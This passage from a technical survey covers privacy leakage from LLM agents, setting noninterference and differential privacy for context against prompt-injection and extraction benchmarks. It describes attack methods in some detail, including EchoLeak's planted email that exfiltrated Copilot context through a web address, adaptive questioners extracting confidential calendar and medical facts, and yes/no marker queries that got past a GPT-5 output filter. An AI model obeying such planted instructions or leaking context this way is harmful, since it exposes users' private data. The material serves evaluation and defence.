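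Li and colleagues scored each attack by combining the share of its claims that were right with the share of stored facts it found. Their attack scored 0.619 out of 1, and the best rival scored 0.100. This comparison favors the new attack because several of the rivals were designed to extract stored text, which this setting hides. A fairer comparison is with a version of the same attack that uses a fixed series of requests. On a smaller set of cases, the fixed version scored 0.281 and the adaptive one 0.651, with about the same number of requests. On three commercial memory services, the attack needed only three requests to score 0.500, though the researchers tested only 20 facts per service and had first confirmed that the service had stored them.

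Two defences that check one response at a time left about 65% and 90% of the attack's success after 16 follow-up requests. A third compares the agent's choice with the one it would have made without the personal information, and withholds the answer once the total difference grows too large. It lowered the attack's average score to 0.187, but no setting both stopped the attack and kept the agent as useful as before. It comes close to testing for noninterference directly but, like the simpler birthday monitors, it can reveal information by refusing to answer.

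Agents that browse the web can reveal facts without writing to anyone. *SPILLage* (2026) points out that a text filter can check what such an agent types into a form but not what its clicks and choice of pages reveal.

### Why reading the replies isn't enough

A definition based on wording counts a reply as safe if it neither states nor implies the secret. A better reader would be enough to fix this test for the request about insulin, but no reader can find 47 in a list of random numbers that doesn't contain it. That leak appears only when one compares the list with those the model would have written for other codes, as probabilistic noninterference requires.

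Filtering by wording can even cause the leak, just as FlowSeal's judge can reveal a diagnosis by blocking only the true one. If an operator discards every draft that contains the door code, the code's absence from the lists can reveal it, even if the model itself had no tendency to avoid it. A model that wrote each of the hundred codes equally often, whatever the real one was, would reveal nothing, but the filter would report a disclosure whenever a list included the real code.

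Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to behave in this neutral way when the possible secrets form a small, known set. But nobody can list all the words and topics that a model would have to treat evenly to hide a medical history. Keeping the secret out of the context, as FIDES can do with the door code, avoids the problem. When a model has to read the secret before it writes, a useful definition has to limit how much the secret can change the probability of each possible reply.

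## Differentially private text from a confidential context

Differential privacy sets a limit of this kind. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 for organisations that publish statistics about people, such as census results, but want to reveal little about any one person. Researchers now also apply it to text that a language model writes from confidential documents.

### The definition

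Let A be an algorithm that takes a database and produces an output partly by chance. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. As Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, state the definition, A is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring databases x and y and every set S of outputs,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(y) ∈ S).

One record can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most about 1.1 if ε is 0.1, 2.7 if ε is 1, and 22,000 if ε is 10. The limit applies to the ratio of the output's probabilities with and without the record, so it covers even very unlikely outputs.

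For an agent, the context takes the place of the database, and the designer chooses which contexts count as neighbouring. Neighbouring contexts might differ in one email, one patient's notes or the door code. If two contexts differ in n such items, the factor grows to e^(nε).

A weaker version, (ε,δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Suppose an assistant states the door code in one reply out of a million and otherwise sends a fixed text. It doesn't satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε, because a reply containing 47 is possible when the code is 47 but impossible when it is 12. It satisfies the weaker version with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

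The weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, permits serious leaks if δ is too large. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe an algorithm that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's entire record. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so the guarantee is only meaningful when δ is far below 1/n.

### What an observer may still conclude

Differential privacy still allows an observer to learn something about a person, as any useful study must. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a clinical study that links smoking to lung disease. An insurer who reads it will raise the premiums of smokers, including those who took no part in the study.

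They therefore compare two posteriors. The observer starts with any prior over databases and sees an output t. The first posterior, b₀, is what the observer should believe if the algorithm used everyone's data. The second, bᵢ, is what the observer should believe if the algorithm had replaced person i's record with a default value and had still produced t. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private, then for every prior, every output and every person,

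distance(b₀, bᵢ) ≤ e^ε − 1,

where the distance is total variation. There is also a converse for ε up to 0.45: if the distance never exceeds ε/2, the algorithm is 3ε-differentially private.

At ε = 0.1, the total variation distance between the two posteriors is at most 0.105. This distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once ε passes 0.69. The same argument gives a tighter bound of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.9999 at ε = 10. At ε = 10, one person's record can therefore make almost any difference to what an observer concludes.

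For the weaker version, Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that if δ < (1 − e^(−ε))²/n, the distance is at most

e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ)

with probability at least 1 − 4√(nδ). For a thousand records, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the distance is at most 0.41, and even this can fail for up to 13% of outputs. The probability also assumes that the observer's prior is right. Suppose an observer is certain that nobody has a certain illness except possibly the first person on the list, when in fact everyone has it. A noisy count near n will convince the observer that the first person is ill, which they wouldn't have concluded without that person's record. The theorem for ε alone holds for every output, so it protects people from mistaken observers too.

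Suppose a clinic's assistant has the notes of 200 patients in its context and tells a caller that Tuesday patients usually can't drive home. If the caller knows that a particular patient has an appointment on Tuesday, the caller learns something about that patient. This violates Shannon's perfect secrecy, because it changes the probabilities the caller assigns to the possible medical reasons for the appointment. But differential privacy allows it, because the assistant would almost certainly have said the same thing without that patient's notes.

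### A bound on the odds

Now let the secret be a single value, and let any two of its values count as neighbouring. The definition then says that for every view v and all values s and s′,

P(v | s) ≤ e^ε · P(v | s′).

If ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal, which is probabilistic noninterference. For any other ε, Bayes' rule gives

P(s | v) / P(s′ | v) ≤ e^ε · P(s) / P(s′),

so the odds between two values can change by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction. The limit therefore also restricts suppression, where a model reveals a number by avoiding it.

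If an observer initially considers k values of the secret equally likely, their best guess after seeing the view is correct with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1). The table gives this maximum for a four-digit code, the client's two-digit door code and the three medical reasons.

| ε | Four-digit code | Two-digit code | Medical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.7% | 58% |
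| 5 | 1.5% | 60% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 69% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

A program can reach these limits by stating the true value with the probability in the table and otherwise picking one of the other values at random. So the same ε can protect a long code reasonably well but barely protect a short one.

Differential privacy limits how much a reply can change an observer's belief, but not how confident the observer ends up. A colleague who thought a gastroscopy was 80% likely before a reply with ε = 1 could be 92% sure after it.

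Published values of ε depend on which databases count as neighbours. Many papers call two databases neighbours if one contains an extra record, so replacing a record takes two steps, a removal and an addition. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) prove in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* that the bound for a replacement is then 2ε. They also show that differential privacy bounds min-entropy leakage, but low leakage doesn't imply a small ε. When any two values of the secret are neighbours, the leakage is at most 1.44ε bits. The assistant that states the two-digit door code once in a million replies leaks about 0.00014 bits on average, but it isn't differentially private for any finite ε.

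### Systems that keep answering

The definition so far covers an algorithm that runs once, but an agent stores new material between replies. *Formal Verification of Differential Privacy for Interactive Systems* (Tschantz, Kaynar and Datta, 2011) extends the definition to systems that take in data and answer questions over time. Its property, differential noninterference, limits how much one additional piece of data can change the probabilities of what an outside user sees during the whole interaction. Like Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, it compares runs that differ only in sensitive input, but it allows the outputs to differ more when the inputs differ more.

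Their main example shows how limited storage can weaken a privacy guarantee. A program answers each question with ε-differential privacy and deletes every record after t questions. The total privacy loss is 2tε, rather than the tε one would expect from adding up the losses from each answer, because the program ignores new records when its storage is full. If the client's record takes the last place, the program ignores another record that it would otherwise have stored. The databases stored with and without the client's record then differ in two records, which doubles the privacy loss from each answer.

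An agent's context has the same problem. If it holds only the latest fifty emails, each new email pushes out an old one, so a designer who counts only the new email would underestimate the privacy loss.

### Private training and private generation

A hospital could train a model on patient records with differential privacy, which limits how much each record can affect the model's weights. This protects the people in the training data but not anything the hospital later puts in the model's context, so the model could still copy a patient's notes from its context into an email.

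Private generation protects the context instead. It changes how the software picks each token and leaves the weights alone, so it doesn't protect the training data. An operator who wants to protect both has to use private training as well. Private training is expensive for large models, and *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) notes that it usually needs thousands of examples, while a context often contains between five and fifty.

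The private generation methods described below need the model's probabilities or scores for every possible next token. An operator can get these from an open model, but many hosted services don't provide them.

### DP-Fusion

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, describe a way to paraphrase a document while limiting what the result reveals about its sensitive details. It works as follows:

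1. A person or a program marks the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates.
2. The model reads the document with placeholders instead of the marked words and computes a public distribution p for the next token.
3. For each group i, the model reads the document with only that group restored and computes a private distribution qᵢ.
4. The software forms the mixture λᵢqᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)p, with the largest λᵢ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of p.
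5. It averages the mixtures for all groups, samples a token from the result, adds it to the paraphrase and returns to step 2.

The distance is the Rényi divergence, which grows with the ratios between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the medical reason is the only group, and the next token decides whether the text mentions fasting. The model mentions fasting with probability 0.1 without the reason and 0.9 with it. Under the mixture, the probability would be 0.13 at the strictest setting that Thareja and colleagues tested and 0.20 at the loosest.

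If the set distance is 2β for every group, the loss for a paraphrase of T tokens with m groups is

ε = T · log((m − 1)/m + e^(4β)/m) + log(1/δ).

The first term is proportional to the length of the text. The second is 6.9 at the δ of 0.001 used in the paper, so this formula never gives an ε below 6.9, however little of the secret the text reveals.

Thareja and colleagues paraphrased European court cases with a small open model. They measured quality by perplexity, which shows how well the protected model predicts the original document. A perfect prediction has a perplexity of 1. In the attack, an observer who knew the rest of the document had to pick the hidden details from five candidates.

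| Method | Perplexity | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.03 | 63% |
| Sensitive words removed | 1.46 | 29% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.459 | 27% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.426 | 29% |

DP-Fusion did far better than two older private methods, whose perplexity was at least 3.9, but hardly better than removing the sensitive words. Even its loosest setting closed only 8% of the gap between redaction and the unprotected model. A judge model rated DP-Fusion's paraphrases above the redacted ones 45% of the time at the strictest setting and 56% at the loosest. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger advantage for documents with more sensitive words, and report one on medical text.

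The formal guarantee is also very weak here. The reported ε ranged from 16 to 66, and adding or removing a whole group counts as one step, so the ε for comparing two possible names can be twice the reported value. Even ε = 16 would allow an observer to be practically certain which of five names was correct. The evidence that an observer can't identify the name therefore comes from the attacks.

The proof covers only marked words. If someone marks "gastroscopy" in the client's notes but not the instruction to fast, the model can use the instruction freely. The guarantee also doesn't hide the length of the marked words, because their placeholders are the same length.

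### InvisibleInk

A method can work with a smaller ε if it draws on many private texts. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) generates artificial documents that resemble a private collection, such as a hospital's discharge summaries. Each artificial document draws on B private texts, and neighbouring collections differ in whether one of those texts is present or blank.

For each token, the model computes a list of scores φᵢ with each private text in its context and a list φ_pub with none. It turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its weight by e. InvisibleInk combines the lists as

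φ = φ_pub + (1/B) Σᵢ clip(φᵢ − φ_pub),

where clip limits every difference to the range from −C to C. One private text can then change a token's score by at most C/B.

An earlier method by Amin and colleagues clipped the scores themselves. Those scores mostly reflect grammar and general knowledge, which the model has without any private text. The differences between the scores with and without the private text are much smaller, so InvisibleInk can use a clipping bound C of about 1, where the earlier method needed about 8.

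When InvisibleInk truncates sampling, it chooses the allowed tokens from the public scores alone. If the k most likely tokens depended on the private texts, one text could make an otherwise impossible token possible, and no finite ε would bound the privacy loss. InvisibleInk also lowers the usual cut-off by 2C/B to include every token that a single private text could have moved into the top k. With k = 100, this adds only about ten tokens.

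For a text of T tokens sampled at temperature τ, the privacy loss is

ρ = TC² / (2B²τ²),

in a unit that one can convert to ε for a chosen δ. Using more texts reduces the loss quickly. With a single private text, 500 tokens, ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, C would have to be about 0.07. The private text could then change the odds between two tokens by at most about 16%, too little for the model to report anything specific.

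Vinod and colleagues tested InvisibleInk on medical notes with a model of 1.1 billion parameters, at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶. They scored the results with MAUVE, which compares the overall distribution of generated and real texts. InvisibleInk scored about 71% to 74% with 8 to 16 model calls per token, while the method by Amin and colleagues scored about 70% to 72% with 64 to 128. InvisibleInk clearly used much less computation, but the model scored 68.6% without any private text, so the private notes added only a few points.

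In a second test, a classifier trained on 500 artificial restaurant and shop reviews sorted real reviews into 50 classes. It was right 33% of the time when trained on InvisibleInk's reviews and 29% when trained on the earlier method's, compared with 2% for guessing. Vinod and colleagues warn that such tests can score bad text too highly, because a few keywords may be enough to identify the class.

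### Private PoEtry

In *Private PoEtry*, the context contains solved examples, such as news stories with their topics, and the model has to label a new case without revealing too much about any one example. The software calls the model once for each example and gets a log-probability for every possible answer. It limits these values to the range from −γ to 0 and adds them up. It then samples an answer y with probability proportional to

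exp(ε · score(y) / 2γ).

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the method is called a product of experts. An older method counted one vote per example, which discarded information about how confident the model was, and then added noise to the count.

The table shows the percentage of correct labels with eight examples and a model of 4 billion parameters. The three private methods used ε = 4.

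| Method | News topics | Types of entity | Types of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.4 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| Noisy voting | 65.5 | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| Random subsets of examples | 80.7 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Private PoEtry | 86.3 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| Examples without privacy | 87.5 | 89.9 | 80.5 |

Private PoEtry comes within three percentage points of the unprotected model on all three tasks, at a lower ε than the other two systems. At ε = 1, an attack that tries to detect whether an example was in the context performs close to chance against it.

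These results benefit from short answers and from examples that agree. With one example and ε = 4, the formula can favour the right answer over each wrong one by a factor of at most 7.4. With fourteen types of entity to choose from, a model relying on that example alone would be right at most 36% of the time. If eight examples agree, the maximum factor is e¹⁶, or nearly nine million.

Romijnders and colleagues suggest using the method for an assistant that draws on a whole inbox to answer new mail, but they tested it only on choosing a label. A written reply needs many tokens, and each one adds to the privacy loss. The model also sees only one example at a time, so it can't combine a calendar entry in one email with an address in another.

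### How the loss adds up

If an algorithm gives n answers, each with ε-differential privacy, the total privacy loss is at most nε. This applies to tokens within a reply as well as to separate replies. For long texts, more careful accounting gives a tighter bound, because an observer rarely gets the most revealing outcome at every step. With InvisibleInk, ρ grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but ε grows roughly with the square root of that number as long as ρ is small, so a text four times as long has about twice the ε.

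Protecting a shared collection is harder because people can keep asking questions about it. *PRIVATE-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that look up private documents to answer questions. If every question counts against every document's privacy budget, a hundred questions at ε = 10 add up to a total ε of 1,000. In the paper's tests, this simple approach needed a total ε above 1,000 to be as useful as the paper's own method.

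Wu and colleagues instead give each document its own privacy budget and draw on it only when a question is close enough to the document's subject. The system stops consulting a document once its budget is used up, which happened after a single use in the main tests. The total privacy budget stayed at about 10 for a hundred questions, and the answers were mostly better than those of a model without documents.

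Anyone who asks about the same subject again gets a worse answer, because the relevant documents are no longer available. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers, since further processing of a private output can't reveal more about the documents. The appointment assistant should store its reply about breakfast and repeat it for the same reason. But it can't stop using the client's notes after one email, because it needs them to plan the rest of the week.

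More recent work hasn't removed these limits. In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrieve 80 documents for each question and have a model answer from each one separately. Their system releases the words that occur in the most answers, but only if a noisy test finds a clear gap between their counts and those of the other words. The model then writes a final answer from the question and the released words.

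Without documents, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 21.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers to a set of factual questions. With documents, it scored 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8, but the documents gave no benefit at ε = 1. The privacy guarantee covers only one question.

*DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) handles contexts of up to 1.8 million tokens, but for a different purpose. Its software replaces words with randomly chosen similar ones before sending a document to an outside model provider. The provider's model reads the altered text in pieces and keeps a running summary. With 1.8 million tokens and ε = 7, 59% of the final answers contained the correct phrase, compared with 18% for a simpler system that also kept a summary.

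This protects the document from the provider but not from people who read the answers, because software on the user's side puts the original words back. Liu and colleagues multiply ε by a distance between the numerical representations of two words, so the guarantee is weaker for words with very different meanings, and their ε isn't comparable with those above.

### Many records or one credential

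Differential privacy suits tasks where many records support the same answer. A clinic could use it to describe how patients usually prepare for a gastroscopy, because the description would hardly change without any one patient's notes. The system by Tang and colleagues keeps only words that many documents support, so it would normally drop a detail found in only one patient's file.

A credential has no other records to support it. If any two codes count as neighbouring, the assistant needs an ε of at least 9.2 to give the nurse the right two-digit code 99% of the time, and at least 13.8 for a four-digit code. At those values, the guarantee permits almost complete disclosure to anyone who reads the message. At ε = 1, the nurse would get the right two-digit code less than 3% of the time. No algorithm can avoid this, because the message to her is useful only if it depends on the code.

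The operator doesn't need differential privacy here, because software can insert the code into the nurse's email, as FIDES does. If the model never sees the code, its messages to everyone else have ε = 0 with no loss of quality.

Privacy is harder to protect when a reply should depend partly on a secret. For example, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the sentence about not eating differ by a factor of 9, so this choice alone has an ε of about 2.2. To reach ε = 1 with equal error rates, the assistant would have to leave the warning out for 27% of clients who must fast and give it to 27% of those who may eat. Most clients would probably prefer an assistant that gets the warning right, even if it lets the colleague know about the fasting.

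## Prompt-injection and extraction tests

Most assistants that read private data have neither a proof of noninterference nor a stated ε, so their operators must rely on tests. An extraction test gives a model or agent a known secret and counts how often an attacker recovers it. A prompt-injection test plants instructions in data the agent reads and counts how often the agent follows them.

### From training data to the context

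Extraction tests began with secrets in training data. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues added random sequences to a model's training text and measured how well the model had memorised them. In 2021, Carlini and another group recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including some names and phone numbers. Lahjouji and Colaco describe memorised training data as the main privacy concern of the chatbot era. An agent's secrets are usually easier to extract because they are in its context, and the model can copy them from there.

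Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, measured how much of this material an attacker can recover through different outputs. They sent 30 extraction prompts to each of several agents and repeated the test five times on each of five models. Two agents that looked up records of earlier tasks revealed every record they had looked up, in every trial. An agent that answered from documents revealed at least one private item in 80% to 98% of trials, but everything it had retrieved in at most 21%. An agent that called tools leaked in 27% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and on whether the attacker saw the tool's input or its result. When the researchers removed the extraction request from its prompts, it leaked in fewer than 7% of trials.

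These figures are counts of copied items. Huang and colleagues also read 200 of the outputs themselves and found leaks in 100. Exact matching had missed 12 of those 100. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, no benchmark yet follows an agent across its databases, files, memory and tools under a single privacy policy.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a vulnerability called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, it could put confidential text from its context into a web address. The employee's browser would then contact that address without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

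EchoLeak violated noninterference against an active observer, because different confidential text would have produced a different request to the outsider's server. The flow was explicit because the request's address contained the text itself. The employee was allowed to read Copilot's answer, so a test that treated only the employee as an observer would have missed the leak.

### How AgentDojo scores an attack

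Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank, and the agent's tool calls change the simulated accounts. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The emails, files and reviews that the agent reads have marked places where the benchmark can insert an attack.

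A test case combines one user task with one injection task. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injection's goal. Ordinary code checks this by inspecting the final state of the accounts. AgentDojo also reports how many user tasks the agent completes, because an agent could resist every attack by refusing every task.

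An agent still counts as secure if it obeys the planted text but mistypes the account number, or if it reveals a secret the injection didn't ask for. FIDES's zero attack success rate is therefore evidence only about particular attacks by an active observer.

The wording of the user's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content called for. An appointment assistant usually works this way when a client has told it to deal with the day's mail.

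### Three games in AgentSecBench

*AgentSecBench* starts from a definition of noninterference with permitted leakage. Let o be untrusted text written by an attacker and o₀ a harmless text. Let L(o) be the information in o that the policy allows the agent to use, and let B be a violation, such as writing a secret or choosing a forbidden tool. The agent satisfies the definition if

|P(B | o) − P(B | o₀)| ≤ ε whenever L(o) = L(o₀).

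Here ε is a tolerance on the difference between two probabilities, not the ε of differential privacy. The condition compares what happens with two different external texts, whereas the noninterference of earlier sections compares what happens with two different secrets. An assistant that put the door code in every mail would satisfy the condition, because an attack would make no difference. The benchmark paper separately defines leakage about a secret as the mutual information between the secret and the response, but its experiments only check for exact markers.

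The benchmark turns the definition into three games:

- **Instruction integrity:** The agent summarises a document whose footer tells it to write a marker. It loses if it writes the marker.
- **Retrieval confidentiality:** The agent answers a question about one customer, but its context also holds another customer's secret and a planted request to reveal it. It loses if it writes the secret.
- **Capability integrity:** A tool's output tells the agent to use a forbidden tool. It loses if it chooses that tool.

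The experiments used two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and 576 runs in total. Each attack had a harmless counterpart, and no violations occurred in the harmless runs. The table gives the number of violations in 16 attacks per game.

| Defence | Wrote the marker | Revealed the secret | Chose the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 |
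| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other customers' records removed | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Forbidden tools removed | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Combination | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first game provides no evidence for any defence, since the attack failed even without one. In the second, delimiters didn't prevent leaks, though with so few runs the rise from 3 to 9 could be chance. Removing the other customer's record protected the secret but did nothing about the forbidden tool.

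For every attack, the benchmark also records whether the defence removed the marker, secret or tool name before the model saw it. The combination always did. This nearly guarantees its zeros, because a model is very unlikely to invent a random marker it has never seen. A diagnosis is much harder to remove than a marker with a known format, because ordinary details can imply it.

### What no successful attacks can show

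One successful attack disproves the claim that a system never leaks, unless the attacker could have guessed the secret. A long confidential passage in a web address proves a leak. If the secret is a two-digit door code, though, a model that doesn't know it would still occasionally write that number in a reply, so one match doesn't prove a leak.

A test in which every attack fails proves much less. If n independent attacks each succeed with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n, so n failed attacks show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. The combined defence in *AgentSecBench* had no violations in 48 attacks, which would put its rate below about 6%. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, an operator needs about 3,000 attacks without a leak. An assistant that faces a thousand such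 attacks a day could still leak about once a day.

The trials must also be independent. The attacks in *AgentSecBench* are variations on three templates, and the models always chose the most likely token, so the 48 runs provide less evidence than 48 independent trials would. In the study by Huang and colleagues, three of the five models leaked from the document agent in exactly 80% of trials in each of the five repetitions, which suggests that the later repetitions added little information.

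Most importantly, the bound covers only attacks drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tested an agent that had a job applicant's calendar and instructions on which entries it could discuss while scheduling an interview. Two earlier attack methods extracted nothing confidential about any of 20 applicants, which puts the success rate of those methods below about 15%. The paper then tested a questioner that chose each question based on the previous answers, for up to 100 turns. This questioner extracted information about confidential meetings for 35% to 45% of applicants and about other job interviews for 55%.

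In a second scenario, the agent answered an insurer's questions on behalf of a hospital. The questioner obtained the patient's family medical history in 55% of cases when it used a model with 8 billion parameters, and in 90% when it used one with 70 billion. An operator who tests with a small attacker model can therefore underestimate how much a larger one would extract. The agent ran on Qwen 2.5, an old model, so these rates may not apply to current models.

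Das and colleagues also tested whether a questioner could infer private facts from what an agent said. In one case, an agent mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly concluded that the patient had depression. The questioner identified the patient's mental health condition in 70% of cases, but it also assigned a condition to every patient who had none. An auditor who knew the truth decided which guesses counted as successes, and a real questioner would not have that help. The questioner's confidence was the share of 20 repeated predictions that agreed. Because a model can repeat the same wrong answer, this share is a poor substitute for the posterior.

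### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

Developers often tested defences on fixed lists of attacks, but the defences did much worse against attackers who adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most with a success rate above 90%, where the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Two of these defences use prompts to emphasise the user's instructions over untrusted data. On AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adapted attacks more than 95%.

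Ma and colleagues got a similar result with a much smaller search. A filter that stopped every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Five defences had kept the success rate of standard attacks near zero on that model, but only Progent did the same against the adapted attacks. Progent restricts an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

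Models have since become much harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But the paper's automated attacker still got models with a reputation for robustness to follow planted instructions, and every model in the study became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. The Gemini models ran without the extra protections Google puts around them, so the results don't show how often attacks on Google's products would succeed.

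Kurakin and colleagues used injected instructions with harmless goals, such as recording someone's vital signs when the user had asked for a tutoring session. A model that refuses to send money to a stranger may recognise the theft without having learned to ignore instructions in data. A test made up only of obviously malicious requests could therefore miss an attack on the appointment assistant, because a planted request to choose a time slot according to the door code also looks harmless.

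These results don't contradict a theorem like LLMbda's, which holds for every text an attacker could write. But when a defence depends on the model's judgement, the evidence for it is only as strong as the strongest attacker it has been tested against.

### Paired runs that differ only in the secret

A tester can check noninterference more directly by changing only the secret. For the appointment assistant, the tester prepares two contexts, one with the code 12 and the other with 47, and keeps the calendar, the clock and the incoming mail the same. After running each context several hundred times, the tester trains a classifier on some of the views and uses it to predict the code behind the others. If the predictions are right more often than chance would explain, the code affects what an observer sees.

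The result also gives a lower bound on the violation. Since a distance of δ between the two distributions of views allows an accuracy of at most (1 + δ)/2, an accuracy of a implies

δ ≥ 2a − 1.

This test needs no list of forbidden words and can detect implicit flows. A result near 50% shows only that this classifier could not tell which of these two codes the agent held in this context. The trained decoders that recovered numbers from lists of random numbers apply the same idea to many secrets at once.

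The pairs must not differ in any other way, which is easy to get wrong. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) studied groups of agents that pass information to one another with no attacker present. Across 485 scenarios, agents disclosed information without authorisation in about 61% to 63% of runs, however they were connected. But secrets could spread further in larger groups, where the secret reached an agent added to the original pair in up to 52% of runs.

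They then looked for secrets that affected behaviour without appearing in any output. They took 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the secret and trained a classifier on 33 features, such as the number of tool calls. After five turns, it could tell the two runs apart with 56.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With 488 runs, that gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Taken at face value, the accuracy would mean δ is at least 0.13.

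Ogundoyin and Ikram traced the signal to how they had built the data. They had always generated the first member of each pair before the second, so the classifier could have learned something about the order. Some features also favoured the same member in pair after pair, although the order of the secrets was arbitrary. They concluded that the result wasn't evidence of a leak.

The same design would have missed most real leaks. Each pair had its own two secrets, so the classifier could learn only differences between first and second members that held across pairs. Its score of 50.0% after twenty turns is therefore poor evidence of noninterference.

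A better test would generate the runs in random order and repeat each context many times. Repetition matters even at temperature zero, because when Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated runs with the same settings at that temperature, only 84% of events were identical. The test would also run one secret under both labels. If the classifier can still tell the two sets apart, the difference comes from the set-up.

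In another test, Ogundoyin and Ikram used a model to check whether protected values could be reconstructed from outputs that didn't disclose them. The model reported 22 successes in 2,954 cases, but a manual check rejected all 22. The 3/n rule would put the rate below about 0.1%, but the cases came from only 485 scenarios, so they weren't independent. The researchers describe checking only the reported successes, not the cases where the model found nothing. The result contrasts with *InferPriv*, where a model often inferred attributes that the replies never named.

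### Checking a stated ε with planted markers

Paired runs can also test a differential privacy guarantee. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, audit systems that label or summarise new material with the help of private examples in the context. Their test has four steps:

1. The auditor creates a marker that nobody would write by accident, such as 64 random hexadecimal digits.
2. In a random half of the runs, the marker replaces one of the private examples.
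3. The auditor sends a query designed to make the output depend on the marker.
4. From the output, the auditor guesses whether the marker was there.

Let T be the share of runs with the marker in which the auditor correctly says "present", and F the share of runs without it in which the auditor wrongly says so. The two contexts are neighbouring, so differential privacy requires T ≤ e^ε · F. It also limits how often the auditor can say "absent" in the two cases. Together, ignoring the usually tiny δ, these conditions give

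ε ≥ max{ log(T/F), log((1 − F)/(1 − T)) }.

Suppose the auditor reports the marker in 60% of the runs that have it and 10% of those that don't. Then ε is at least log 6, or about 1.8. If the developer promised ε = 1 and the test had enough runs to rule out chance, either the proof or the code is wrong. If the developer promised ε = 10, the result is consistent with that promise but doesn't confirm it, because a better query might reveal more.

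Choi and colleagues applied the test to two private methods, one for choosing labels and one for generating text. The measured ε rose with the stated ε, then levelled off far below it. Much of this gap came from the methods' design. Both divide the examples into ten groups, get one answer from each and combine the answers with added noise. The marker can change only one of the ten answers, so its effect is hard to see even without noise. When they used a single group, the measured ε came close to the stated ε.

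The number of runs limits what an audit can establish. Choi and colleagues normally used 100 runs. If an auditor made no mistakes in 50 runs with the marker and 50 without it, the 3/n rule would still allow each error rate to be as high as 6%. The lower bound on ε would then be about 2.7, however much the system leaked.

The test also works on systems without a formal guarantee. Choi and colleagues protected a model with strict instructions and had GPT-5 block any answer that revealed private material. This stopped a prompt injection that asked for the private examples. But the auditor could ask the model to answer 1 if the marker was in its context and 0 if it wasn't. GPT-5 let these answers through, so the auditor could tell almost perfectly whether the marker was there.

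The auditor in this test already knew the marker, so it didn't extract anything new. A stranger couldn't use the method to find 64 unknown hexadecimal digits, but they could ask about each of the hundred possibilities for a two-digit door code.

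## One assistant under every definition

Suppose a stranger repeatedly asks the appointment assistant for a random two-digit number. The client's door code is equally likely to be any of the hundred values from 00 to 99. The assistant protects the code by never writing it, so it draws each number independently and uniformly from the other 99. The stranger knows the assistant does this but doesn't know the code. Each number counts as one reply, so an email with twenty numbers counts as twenty replies.

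### A code that never appears

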